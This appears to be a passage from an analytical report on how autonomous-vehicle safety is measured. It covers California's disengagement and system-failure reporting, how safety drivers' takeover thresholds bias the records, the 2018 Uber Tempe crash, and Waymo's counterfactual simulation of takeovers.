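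The California DMV dropped disengagement reporting because such reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Some commenters on the draft wanted the new measure because they feared that companies would have to report many routine deactivations. The DMV agreed, and said the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

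The DMV's statement misdescribes section 227.50, which never required companies to report routine exits and required them to report a precautionary takeover only if it was needed for safe operation. The DMV may have been describing what some companies did in practice, since a cautious company could have reported more than it had to. In that case the rule's wording was not the problem, and the DMV could have enforced the definition or tightened it. The statement makes the change look like a way to remove uninformative reports, but the rule had never required many of them.

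### Early takeovers under the new definition

The imaginary fleet from earlier had 200 takeovers in a million miles. Of these, 150 were planned exits and 50 were urgent, and the urgent ones prevented ten collisions. A company that followed section 227.50 would have reported the 50 urgent takeovers. Suppose that 20 of those came after a malfunction, such as a sensor cutting out, and that in the other 30 everything was running normally but the safety driver did not like what the car was about to do. The new rule requires the company to report only the 20 that followed a malfunction.

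If the 20 takeovers still counted include all ten that prevented a collision, the new rule has removed only false alarms, 30 of them. If those ten are spread evenly over the original 50, the rule has also removed six of the ten. The second case seems closer to how these cars fail. A system can often detect that a camera has failed and slow down or ask for help, but it is much less likely to detect that it has misjudged a cyclist, because every component is working as intended.

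A company could read the definition more broadly and count the misjudged cyclist as "degraded" driving. The form's list of causes supports this reading because it includes other road users' actions, weather and construction, none of which is a broken part. But "malfunction" and "on a sustained basis" both suggest a lasting defect rather than one bad decision. The company decides which reading to use. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), commenting on the draft with the city's police and fire departments, called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement".

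The earlier a safety driver takes over, the less evidence the log contains that the car was about to fail. If the driver waits until the car has plainly failed to slow down, the log contains an obvious error. A more careful driver takes over two seconds earlier, when the car has not yet done anything wrong and might still have braked. The log then contains no malfunction, and the company can honestly treat the takeover as a precaution.

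Under the old rule, cautious drivers made a car look worse than it was, because their unnecessary takeovers were counted. The DMV fairly objected to this, saying that the data should not reflect "conservative safety practices". The new rule can have the opposite effect and make a car with cautious drivers look better than it is. A fleet's reported failures will depend under either rule on how readily its drivers take over, which varies between drivers, as the next section discusses.

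The California DMV requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a sensor failure because its simulation showed no crash. But the rule does not require companies to simulate precautionary takeovers to find out whether they prevented a failure, and a company that never does so will never find the ones it should have reported.

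The old reports also recorded who or what had ended autonomous mode, so a reader who thought safety drivers took over too readily could exclude their takeovers and look only at the disengagements that the technology initiated. The new regulation does not list that field for system failures. The DMV could have obtained its narrower count and kept the other data by using a form that recorded every urgent takeover and marked the ones that followed a malfunction.

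### Hard braking and mileage

Reports of hard braking might make up for some of this. The threshold of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw a passenger against the seat belt, and a loss of 3 m/s is about 7 mph. The company must also report what the car was braking for, its distance and the closing speed. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on a pedestrian 20 metres ahead would hit them in two seconds if it did not brake. The old disengagement reports did not include the data needed to calculate that time.

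SFMTA supported the requirement but pointed out that hard braking can be an excellent response to something nobody could have foreseen, or the result of driving too fast towards something a prudent driver would have noticed. Its main complaint was about the 35 mph floor. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has virtually no roads with a limit that high, so SFMTA expected that companies would probably report no hard braking there, even though the city had seen more automated driving than anywhere else in California. It added that a pedestrian's risk of death can be as high as 25% at impact speeds below 35 mph, but the DMV kept the floor.

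Takeovers censor this record as well, because the rule covers braking only when the automated system does it in autonomous mode. If a child runs out and the safety driver brakes first, the company has no braking event to report, and no system failure either unless it decides that the car was malfunctioning. The closest calls may therefore be the most likely to be missing from both counts.

SFMTA asked for mileage reports broken down by county and large city, but the final rules require only a total for each car. Analysts will know where each system failure happened to within about ten metres, but they can't calculate a failure rate for San Francisco or any other place without knowing how many miles the fleet drove there.

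The new counts also create incentives, because they are part of permit applications. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to offer a commercial service to submit a year of reports. All applicants report crashes and hard braking. Applicants with Level 3 cars, which still need a person ready to take over, also report system failures, while those with Level 4 or 5 robotaxis report immobilisations instead.

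A robotaxi company therefore has more reason to worry about hard braking than about system failures. The good way to reduce hard braking is to slow down earlier, but the company could instead limit the software to braking just below the threshold, which would lengthen stopping distances. From 35 mph, a car needs about 25 metres to stop at 4.9 m/s² and about 15 metres at 8 m/s², which is possible on dry tarmac. The company could also encourage its safety drivers to brake before the software does. All of this could happen without bad faith, because engineers tend to improve whatever number their managers look at.

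Each reported event matters more because the minimum test mileage is low. Most companies need only 50,000 autonomous miles before they can apply. That distance would have meant about 77 disengagements at Nuro's 2025 rate and fewer than one at Zoox's. Even if a company had no collisions in 50,000 miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 60 collisions per million miles. Truck companies need far more miles and may drive most of them in other states, but only if they file the same reports for those miles as California requires. This removes one advantage of testing trucks elsewhere.

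It is unclear how much of this the public will see. The California DMV lets companies mark confidential business information in what they submit, and a redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law. SFMTA's concerns included a move away from public data, and it asked the DMV to publish the reporting templates, which it believed only manufacturers would receive.

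### Crashes that follow a takeover

California bases its crash reporting on Standing General Order 2021-01 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Companies must send the DMV the full federal report for each crash in the state. The DMV wrote the June 2025 version of the order into its own rules, so the requirement would remain even if NHTSA withdrew the order.

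Disengagement reports left open whether a crash should be attributed to the automation if it switched off a second before impact. The federal order sensibly covers any crash in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A company therefore can't leave a crash out of the record on the grounds that the safety driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment or the system switched itself off. In Wang and Zhou's braking takeovers, the danger typically peaked soon after the handover, so 30 seconds is ample. The window also includes some crashes that the human caused, since a car at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in that time, but an analyst can remove those later. The order also applies to Level 2 driver assistance, which California's testing rules leave out.

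Federal reports cover only crashes. When the safety driver takes over in time to prevent one, the federal record contains nothing, and the state record contains an entry only if the company decides there was a malfunction.

California requires each autonomous car to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision that occurs "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Read literally, this excludes a collision one second after a human takes over. The DMV can ask for the 30 seconds of data before any reported collision, but the company may not have been required to keep it.

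## When safety operators decide to take over

California's old and new reports both depend on a judgement a safety driver makes in a second or two. The driver sees a cyclist wobble or a van edge forward, gauges the danger, and takes over if it seems great enough. A driver's takeover threshold is the level of perceived danger at which they act. Two drivers with different thresholds will produce different records from the same robot.

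### One robot, two operators

Signal detection theory describes decisions of this kind. It grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, when operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. For a safety operator, a hit is a takeover that prevents a collision, a false alarm is an unnecessary takeover, and a miss is a collision the operator failed to prevent. In the remaining cases, the operator rightly leaves the robot alone.

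Suppose a robot car has 1,000 conflicts (close encounters with other road users). Without a safety driver, 10 would end in a collision. A cautious operator and a tolerant one each supervise the car through the same 1,000 conflicts.

| | Cautious operator | Tolerant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 300 | 30 |
| Hits | 10 | 9 |
| False alarms | 290 | 21 |
| Misses (recorded collisions) | 0 | 1 |
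| Conflicts rightly left alone | 700 | 969 |
| Share of takeovers that prevented a collision (q) | 3.3% | 30% |

The takeover rate differs tenfold between the operators, although the car is the same. Someone who saw only the takeover counts would conclude that the more tolerant operator had the better car.

The earlier rule, which adds takeovers × q to the observed collisions, gives the correct total of 10 for both operators, but only when it uses each operator's own q. Applying the tolerant operator's 30% to the cautious operator's 300 takeovers would give 90 hidden collisions, while applying the cautious operator's 3.3% to the tolerant operator's takeovers would give a total of two collisions. Researchers therefore can't apply an estimate of q from one group of safety drivers to another without checking that their thresholds are similar.

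The theory also separates an operator's threshold from their ability to tell dangerous conflicts from harmless ones. Suppose that perceived danger follows a bell curve for the harmless conflicts, and the same curve shifted upwards for the dangerous ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The tolerant operator caught 9 of the 10 dangerous conflicts and took over in 21 of the 990 harmless ones, so d′ is 1.28 + 2.03, or about 3.3. This operator's threshold is 2.03 standard deviations above the average harmless conflict. The cautious operator took over in 290 of the 990 harmless conflicts, which puts the threshold at 0.54. With the same d′, the cautious operator would catch 99.7% of the dangerous conflicts, which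 is consistent with catching all ten. The two operators may therefore be equally good at telling dangerous conflicts from harmless ones and differ only in how much danger they accept.

The cautious operator prevents one more collision but makes 269 more needless takeovers. Those takeovers are worthwhile if the collision would have killed someone, so a company has good reason to tell its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. Its log will then consist mostly of false alarms, and differences between its log and that of a company that tells drivers to wait will be partly due to the instructions.

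Needless takeovers also carry some risk. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype hit it.

### Differences between companies and years

Banerjee and colleagues analysed California's reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which cover 144 cars, 1.1 million autonomous miles and 5,328 disengagements. The table gives rates calculated from their counts for six of the companies, and the share of disengagements that the driver started.

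| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, first report | Second report | Started by the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 589 | 499 | 53% |
| Cruise | 473 | 15 | All listed as planned tests |
| Nissan | 71 | 7 | 46% |
| Volkswagen | 17 | No report | 0% |
| Tesla | No miles reported | 331 | 2% |
| Waymo | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |

Nissan's rate fell tenfold from one report to the next, the same as the gap between the two imaginary operators. We can't tell from the counts how much of the change came from the software and how much from the drivers, and the same is true of Nuro's later figures.

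The share of disengagements that drivers initiate doesn't reveal their threshold for taking over either. It is about half at both Waymo and Mercedes-Benz, although their disengagement rates differ by a factor of several hundred or more. Volkswagen reported none, which would mean that no driver took over without a prompt from the system in almost 15,000 miles. It seems more likely that Volkswagen left such takeovers out. Cruise and Bosch reported all their disengagements as planned, but Banerjee and colleagues took this to mean that only the tests were planned and the disengagements arose naturally.

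Banerjee and colleagues also found about 18 disengagements per accident at Waymo and 20 at Cruise, but 135 at Nissan and 572 at Delphi. They suggest that the companies classified the severity of disengagements differently, but different takeover thresholds could produce the same pattern. Nissan and Delphi had only one accident each, so their ratios are weak evidence for either explanation.

California's form did not ask which safety driver was in the seat, so outsiders can't use these reports to measure differences between drivers. That would require a company's own shift records.

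### Reaction times, trust and vigilance

Some companies also reported drivers' reaction times, measured from the system's failure alert to the driver taking control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average of 0.83 seconds in early California data, with a similar distribution across companies. Banerjee and colleagues found an average of 0.85 seconds in an overlapping set of reports. At 45 mph, a car covers about 17 metres in that time. Some reactions were much slower, forming a long tail in the data, although one Volkswagen entry of nearly four hours is probably an error.

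These figures are for drivers who have just received an alert. When the software misjudges a cyclist and doesn't detect the mistake, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the danger unaided. Drivers with almost identical reaction times can therefore have very different takeover thresholds.

Drivers who respond quickly to an alert may still respond wrongly. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* reports an experiment with drivers in three age groups. After taking control, more than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking, and a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. Everyone received a sound and a visual warning, but half said they had not seen the visual one. Professional safety drivers have more training, so they may make fewer errors.

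Operators' trust in a system can also change as they get used to it. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, 12 of 24 people who tried an automated car said in interviews that their trust in it had grown over time. One said their trust grew when they saw the car react to a complex situation before they could. Two participants had complained about the car's braking or its speed near pedestrians. The trust people report may not match when they would take over, but a safety driver who trusts the car more will probably wait longer.

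Banerjee and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the miles a company had driven, and concluded that drivers become less alert as the technology improves. The correlations are real but small, at 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 4% of the variation in either company's reaction times. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times also differed by type of road and disengagement, both of which could have changed as the miles accumulated.

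Better evidence comes from other fields. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. The NTSB calls the result automation complacency.

Complacency can reduce takeovers and increase misses in two ways. An operator may see the danger but wait longer to act, which raises the threshold for taking over. Or the operator may stop looking properly, which lowers d′ because dangerous and harmless conflicts become harder to tell apart. The takeover log alone may not show which has happened, but a camera pointed at the driver can help.

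A fleet can therefore record more collisions even as its cars improve. Suppose new software cuts the dangerous conflicts in the example from 10 to 5, but the cautious operator has relaxed and now catches only 4 of them. Recorded collisions rise from zero to one.

### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and it carried one safety driver. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

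| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
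| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The driver's steering ended autonomous mode just before the collision, so the car was technically under manual control when it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

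When predicting paths, the software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had consistently tracked and classified them as pedestrians. Each time it reclassified the woman, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object.

Uber had deliberately left emergencies to the safety driver. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software suppressed braking for one second whenever a situation called for very hard braking. After that second, it braked hard only if braking within its limit of 7 m/s² could prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the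 collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber expected the safety driver to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Uber had already set a high threshold for the software because a human was there. The two high thresholds together left little time to correct a mistake, even for an attentive driver.

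The Tempe driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the console. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. A lower takeover threshold would not have helped her while she was looking away, because she had not perceived any danger.

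The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which gave the remaining person more to do. Uber rarely checked the camera recordings that could have revealed her behaviour. She knew the route well, having completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

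Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. Yet safety drivers told investigators they routinely met jaywalkers in autonomous mode. By taking over for these pedestrians, the drivers may have prevented crashes that would have revealed the software's weakness.

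### Eight people supervising a learning robot

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers under much more controlled conditions. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched the arm and its surroundings from two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The study produced 24 training runs and about 2,000 attempts.

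A separate program, trained for each task, estimated how close the robot was to success at each moment. The robot's recent progress had typically stalled or reversed before a takeover, but the quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not a person intervened. This pattern held for all eight participants. The threshold for taking over therefore seems to apply to an impression that builds up over time. A safety driver may likewise tolerate one hesitation at a junction but take over at the third.

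However, Teegavarapu and colleagues had the participants intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress". The finding that participants intervened when progress stalled is therefore partly a result of the protocol. Nobody could get hurt in the simulation, so the study is also better evidence about impatience with a slow robot than about fear of a dangerous one.

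Takeovers remained hard to predict. On held-out data, a model based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on the quality of the robot's current action identified 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. The progress model used the same threshold for everyone, so differences between people may account for some of its errors.

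The corrections were often no better than what the robot was doing. The human action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over.

These scores may be somewhat unfair to the humans. The scoring program had learned its own way of doing each task, so a person who grasped an object from the other side could lose marks for a workable plan. The participants also used a simplified control interface. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every takeover as proof that the robot was wrong and the human right.

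The rule for when to intervene affected which learning method looked best. In a second experiment, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods using four human supervisors and three simulated ones. The simulated supervisor that intervened based on progress produced the same ranking as the people. The other two, which intervened at random or in response to poor actions, produced different rankings. The perfect match may be partly luck, since there were so few people and methods. Still, the changes in ranking mean that a comparison between robots can depend on their supervisors.

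### Making takeovers comparable

The simplest way to bring drivers' thresholds closer together is to give them written criteria. A company could tell its drivers to take over whenever the car is closing on a pedestrian and has not begun to brake two seconds before impact. But nobody can calculate times to collision in their head, and a driver who feels uneasy earlier should not have to wait. It is safer for the company to let drivers take over whenever they have any doubt, and to apply the criteria later when it classifies the takeovers.

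After a takeover, the tablet in Uber's cars showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. An immediate label is less affected by hindsight than a later report, but it still depends on what the driver considers hazardous. Using the tablet can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road, a problem the NTSB raised, so a spoken note would be better.

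Several people could instead judge the same recordings, each stopping at the moment of takeover so that the raters don't know what happened next. Their agreement needs careful measurement. Suppose the two imaginary operators rate all 1,000 conflicts, and the cautious one's 300 takeovers include all of the tolerant one's 30. They agree on 730 conflicts, or 73%, which sounds respectable. But with such different takeover rates, they would agree on 68.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

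(0.73 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) = 0.13

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these two raters hardly agree. The recordings must include conflicts where nobody took over, or raters can't find the dangerous moments that a tolerant driver let pass. Raters at a desk also can't feel the car move. Even unanimous raters can be wrong. Whether a takeover prevented harm is a separate question that needs simulation.

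A statistical model can adjust for differences between operators if the company records who was driving. In its simplest form:

log(expected takeovers) = log(miles) + software effect + route effect + operator effect

The cautious operator's effect would be higher than the tolerant one's by log 10. If there are many operators, a mixed-effects model can treat their effects as draws from a common distribution, so that a few unusual miles from one person don't produce an extreme estimate. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* applies such a model to an automated shuttle. Hong and colleagues found that cars within a fleet disengaged at similar rates, but this does not show that their drivers had similar thresholds, because when drivers swap cars, each car's rate reflects the habits of several drivers.

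The model works only if some operators test more than one software version. Suppose two versions are equally good, but a cautious operator tests the old one and a tolerant operator tests the new one, each over 1,000 conflicts. Takeovers fall from 300 to 30, and no calculation can separate the effect of the software from that of the operator. If each operator instead handles half of the conflicts with each version, both versions have 165 takeovers and the false improvement disappears.

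Rotation doesn't remove drift, because everyone may relax during the months between the old version and the new one. The company would have to bring back the old version periodically, ideally without telling operators which one they were supervising. That would be hard to justify on public roads if the old version had a known dangerous fault, but a closed track or old recordings would work. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its drivers. Repeating such tests throughout their employment would give a direct estimate of how many dangerous conflicts they miss, though drivers who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than late on an ordinary shift.

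## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

Even if every rater agrees that a takeover looked urgent, nobody knows whether the car would have hit anything. Engineers estimate this with counterfactual simulation. They start from the recording of the takeover and calculate how the next few seconds would have gone with the software still driving. The share of all takeovers that end in a simulated collision is an estimate of q.

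### From the takeover to a graded contact

Schwall and colleagues use an imaginary case to explain Waymo's five-step procedure. A self-driving car slows down because a pedestrian is standing near a crosswalk, and another car is following it. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed.

1. Engineers take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
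2. They run the driving software from that state and calculate how the car would have moved. Here it slows down a lot before driving on.
3. They compare the simulated car's positions with the recorded positions of everyone else. The following car never had to brake in reality, so its recorded path may run straight through the simulated car.
4. Where paths overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would try to avoid a collision. The following driver now brakes after a short delay.
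5. If the two still touch, they grade the contact by how likely it is to injure someone.

For the published results, step 2 used the software version that had been driving at the time. Waymo had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve its newer software, so testing the newer version on them would have biased the results in its favour.

The model in step 4 starts with what the other person expected to happen. When something else happens, the person brakes or swerves after a response time, within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo calibrated the model on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. The model has different versions for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different surprises, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction.

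To assign the S0 to S3 grades in step 5, Waymo estimates how abruptly the impact changes each vehicle's velocity and uses national crash data to convert this into a chance of injury. S0 means no injury is expected, S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and S3, the highest grade, means critical injuries are possible. Waymo also marks the S1 contacts that would set off an airbag in either vehicle. For a front airbag, that means a change in speed of at least 10 mph.

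### 6.1 million miles in Phoenix

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers aboard. They say their study is the first to publish every actual and simulated contact over millions of miles. It also covers the 65,000 driverless miles mentioned earlier. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the cars drove at all hours, though not in heavy rain or dust storms.

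There were 20 actual contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact in simulation. The two actual contacts that came out worse in simulation count as simulated, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

The study doesn't give the number of disengagements, but it reports that more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. The 27 that did lead to contact were less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Under California's narrower legal definition, Waymo reported about one every 12,000 miles over a partly overlapping period. Most of the Phoenix disengagements were therefore probably routine, and the 99.9% figure is weak evidence of what would have happened without the urgent takeovers.

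| | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| **All contacts** | **18** | **29** |
| Graded S1 | 4 | 13 |
| Severe enough for an airbag | 3 | 5 |

Safety drivers seem to have prevented almost all the angled collisions but few of the rear-end ones, which makes sense because a driver can do little about a car coming from behind. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, and in ten of them the difference in speed was less than 6 mph. In four of the simulated angled collisions, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car made the turn and collided.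 Someone who saw only the actual contacts would conclude that the main danger to these cars was being hit from behind.

The study is only weak evidence that the simulated contacts were more severe on average than the actual ones. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 13 (45%) were S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts (22%), but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test), and the share severe enough for an airbag is 17% in both groups. The study is better evidence that the record was missing serious collisions, since adding the simulations raises the number of airbag-level collisions from three to eight.

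No contact, actual or simulated, reached S2 or S3. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles are too few to show how often such collisions happen. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as one every two million miles, even if every simulation was accurate. In one simulated collision that was close to S2, an oncoming driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the car slowed by only 12 mph before impact. Slightly weaker braking might have raised the severity to S2.

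### The wrong-way driver

Late one night, a Waymo car with a safety driver aboard met another car coming towards it in its own lane. The safety driver took over, and the cars did not collide. In a simulation without the takeover, the software detects the other car and brakes fully to a stop. The other car then hits it at 29 mph, hard enough to set off an airbag.

Step 4 would normally have given the other driver a chance to brake or swerve. Waymo instead assumed the other car would have stayed on its recorded path, because the circumstances suggested its driver was badly impaired or exhausted.

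If the other driver was alert, took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s², they could have stopped from 29 mph in about 31 metres. If they had noticed the stationary car from further away than that, they would not have hit it. If they had noticed it a little later, they would have hit it at a lower speed, perhaps too low to trigger an airbag. With the same recordings and the same Waymo software, the result ranges from no contact to one of the eight most serious events in the study, depending on how the other driver is assumed to behave.

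Waymo's assumption that the other driver was too impaired to respond is reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road at night, and it raises Waymo's own collision count. But it is still a guess, and a probability would reflect that uncertainty better than a yes or no. If there was an 80% chance that the driver was too impaired to respond, the event should add 0.8 to the expected number of collisions.

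Similar doubts apply to much of the study. In nearly every contact, including all eight of the most severe, another road user had broken a rule or driven carelessly, and a model of how people normally avoid collisions is probably least reliable for people behaving that way.

### Errors in the replay

The procedure is better at removing false collisions than at finding missed ones. If the simulated car overlaps with someone's recorded path, step 4 lets that person react, and the collision may disappear. If there is no overlap, the procedure ends there. Suppose a cyclist is about to ride into the car's lane when the safety driver takes over and brakes hard, and the cyclist hears the tyres squeal and stops. The simulated car passes the stopped cyclist, so the engineers record no contact. But without the squeal, the cyclist might have kept going. Schwall and colleagues accept that some disengagements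 with no simulated contact might have been collisions if the safety driver hadn't taken over, for example because the other person was distracted.

The published results can also miscount collisions because they use a single fixed response for each situation, which Waymo chose for transparency and simplicity. Suppose that in 100 takeovers the driver behind would have had 1.5 seconds to start braking, and that one driver in five needs longer. A model with a typical response time of one second predicts no collisions, although about 20 would have happened. If the driver behind had only 0.9 seconds, the same model would predict 100 collisions, even though some quick drivers would have stopped in time.

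The remedy is to simulate each takeover many times with different responses and record the share of runs that end in a collision. Adding up these shares across all takeovers gives the expected number of hidden collisions. Schwall and colleagues suggest this as an improvement, and according to Waymo's 2020 safety overview, the company was already using both single-response and probabilistic models. The probabilistic version depends heavily on the slowest responses, which are rare and so hard to measure.

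The moment at which the simulation starts also matters, because drivers often begin to brake or steer before the system disengages, as Wang and Zhou found in driver-assistance cars. Suppose a safety driver brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.3 seconds before the software switches off. If the simulation starts at the switch-off, the simulated car begins 1.2 m/s slower than it would have been without the driver. If the car was originally travelling at 13 m/s, this shortens its stopping distance from about 12 metres to 10 when it brakes at 7 m/s², which could easily turn a collision into a near miss. Starting the simulation before the driver's first movement would avoid this.

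Sensor recordings also limit the simulation, because after a takeover the cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record only the view from where the human drives the car. If the human stops short of a junction, the recordings lack the view the car would have had from the middle of it without the takeover. The two views may be nearly the same for the first second or so. But in two of the airbag-level simulations from Phoenix, something blocked the view between the Waymo car and a vehicle pulling out, so how soon the software could detect that vehicle depended on the car's exact position. In one of these simulations, the car slowed by 23 mph before the impact, and in the other it hardly had time to brake.

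The simulations are also short, and Schwall and colleagues grade only the first impact. They found that 99% of police-reported crashes between vehicles in similar driving conditions had either no second collision or one no worse than the first, compared with 95% of fatal crashes. Leaving out later impacts is therefore a small omission, but it matters more for the worst crashes.

Finally, Waymo used its own proprietary models and recordings to evaluate its own cars. It was strict in some respects, counting even the gentlest contacts and providing diagrams of the eight most severe events so that others could examine them. But readers can't examine the roughly 27,000 disengagements in which the simulations found no contact, where any error that made the cars look safer would be hidden. An outside laboratory could rerun a random sample with its own model of human behaviour. A regulator could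 also keep a set of recordings whose outcomes only it knew, and ask each company to predict what happened.

### Learned drivers and reconstructed streets

A more flexible way to make other road users react is to train simulated drivers and run them all again. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) did this at simulated junctions without traffic lights. They trained the other drivers by trial and error to follow a route without hitting anything, and selected drivers with different styles. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by about a human reaction time and reran it, either with different settings for the program that planned the car's path or with a specially trained collision-avoiding driver in its place. If any of these changes avoided the collision, they classified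 the failure as avoidable.

The researchers changed the car's behaviour after a simulated crash, which answers a slightly different question, but their technique could also be used for takeovers. Every nearby driver would respond to the simulated car, including those whose recorded paths never crossed its path. Running the same takeover with 100 different sets of drivers would give a probability of a crash, though the learned drivers may not resemble real ones. Simulated drivers trained to avoid collisions on ordinary routes are unlikely to include someone driving the wrong way late at night.

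Simulated drivers can be judged against real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated and recorded drivers on reaction time, response time and how hard they brake. Drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, and so do those in the paper's simulator, CrashSim. Under two competing methods, LD-scene and Strive, simulated drivers mostly keep accelerating into the conflict. Crashes are a useful check but a biased sample of human responses, because they exclude drivers who responded well enough to avoid crashing. A model fitted only to crashes would probably predict too many collisions after takeovers. Waymo also uses near-collisions, which is an advantage here.

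Other simulations start from human crashes instead of takeovers. For example, *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tests Baidu's Apollo software in situations based on crashes between human drivers, rather than in emergencies that arose while Apollo was driving. Some newer counterfactual work aims to improve driving decisions rather than measure failures. *XMind* (2026) describes two recent methods that use simulated alternatives mainly to train or correct driving software, while XMind itself stores such results for the car to consult in later decisions.

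Engineers can fill in missing sensor views by building a three-dimensional model of the street from the recordings and calculating what the cameras would have seen from another position. NeuroNCAP, a safety benchmark, does this with a neural network, and the simulated car's decisions determine what it sees next. But a high safety score can be misleading. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that one version of a driving model accidentally learned to avoid the road, so it never met the hazards in the test and scored exceptionally well. When engineers simulate a drive without the takeover, they should also check that the car reached the danger before they record that it avoided a collision.

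Reconstruction works only near the original route. According to Waymo (2026), the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never saw the missing parts. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes the same criticism. Both companies have turned to generative world models, AI models that produce new sensor data as the simulated car moves. Waymo's model produces camera and lidar data, and its engineers can use it to explore whether a car that yielded could have safely kept going. The company's announcement shows examples of these simulated drives but gives no error rates.

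### When a world model leaves out the other car

A generated video can look realistic but misrepresent what was on the street. Suppose a van pulled out just after a takeover. If the world model's input includes only what happened before the takeover, nothing in that input indicates that the van will appear. The model may then generate a realistic video in which the side street is empty and the simulated car drives through safely.

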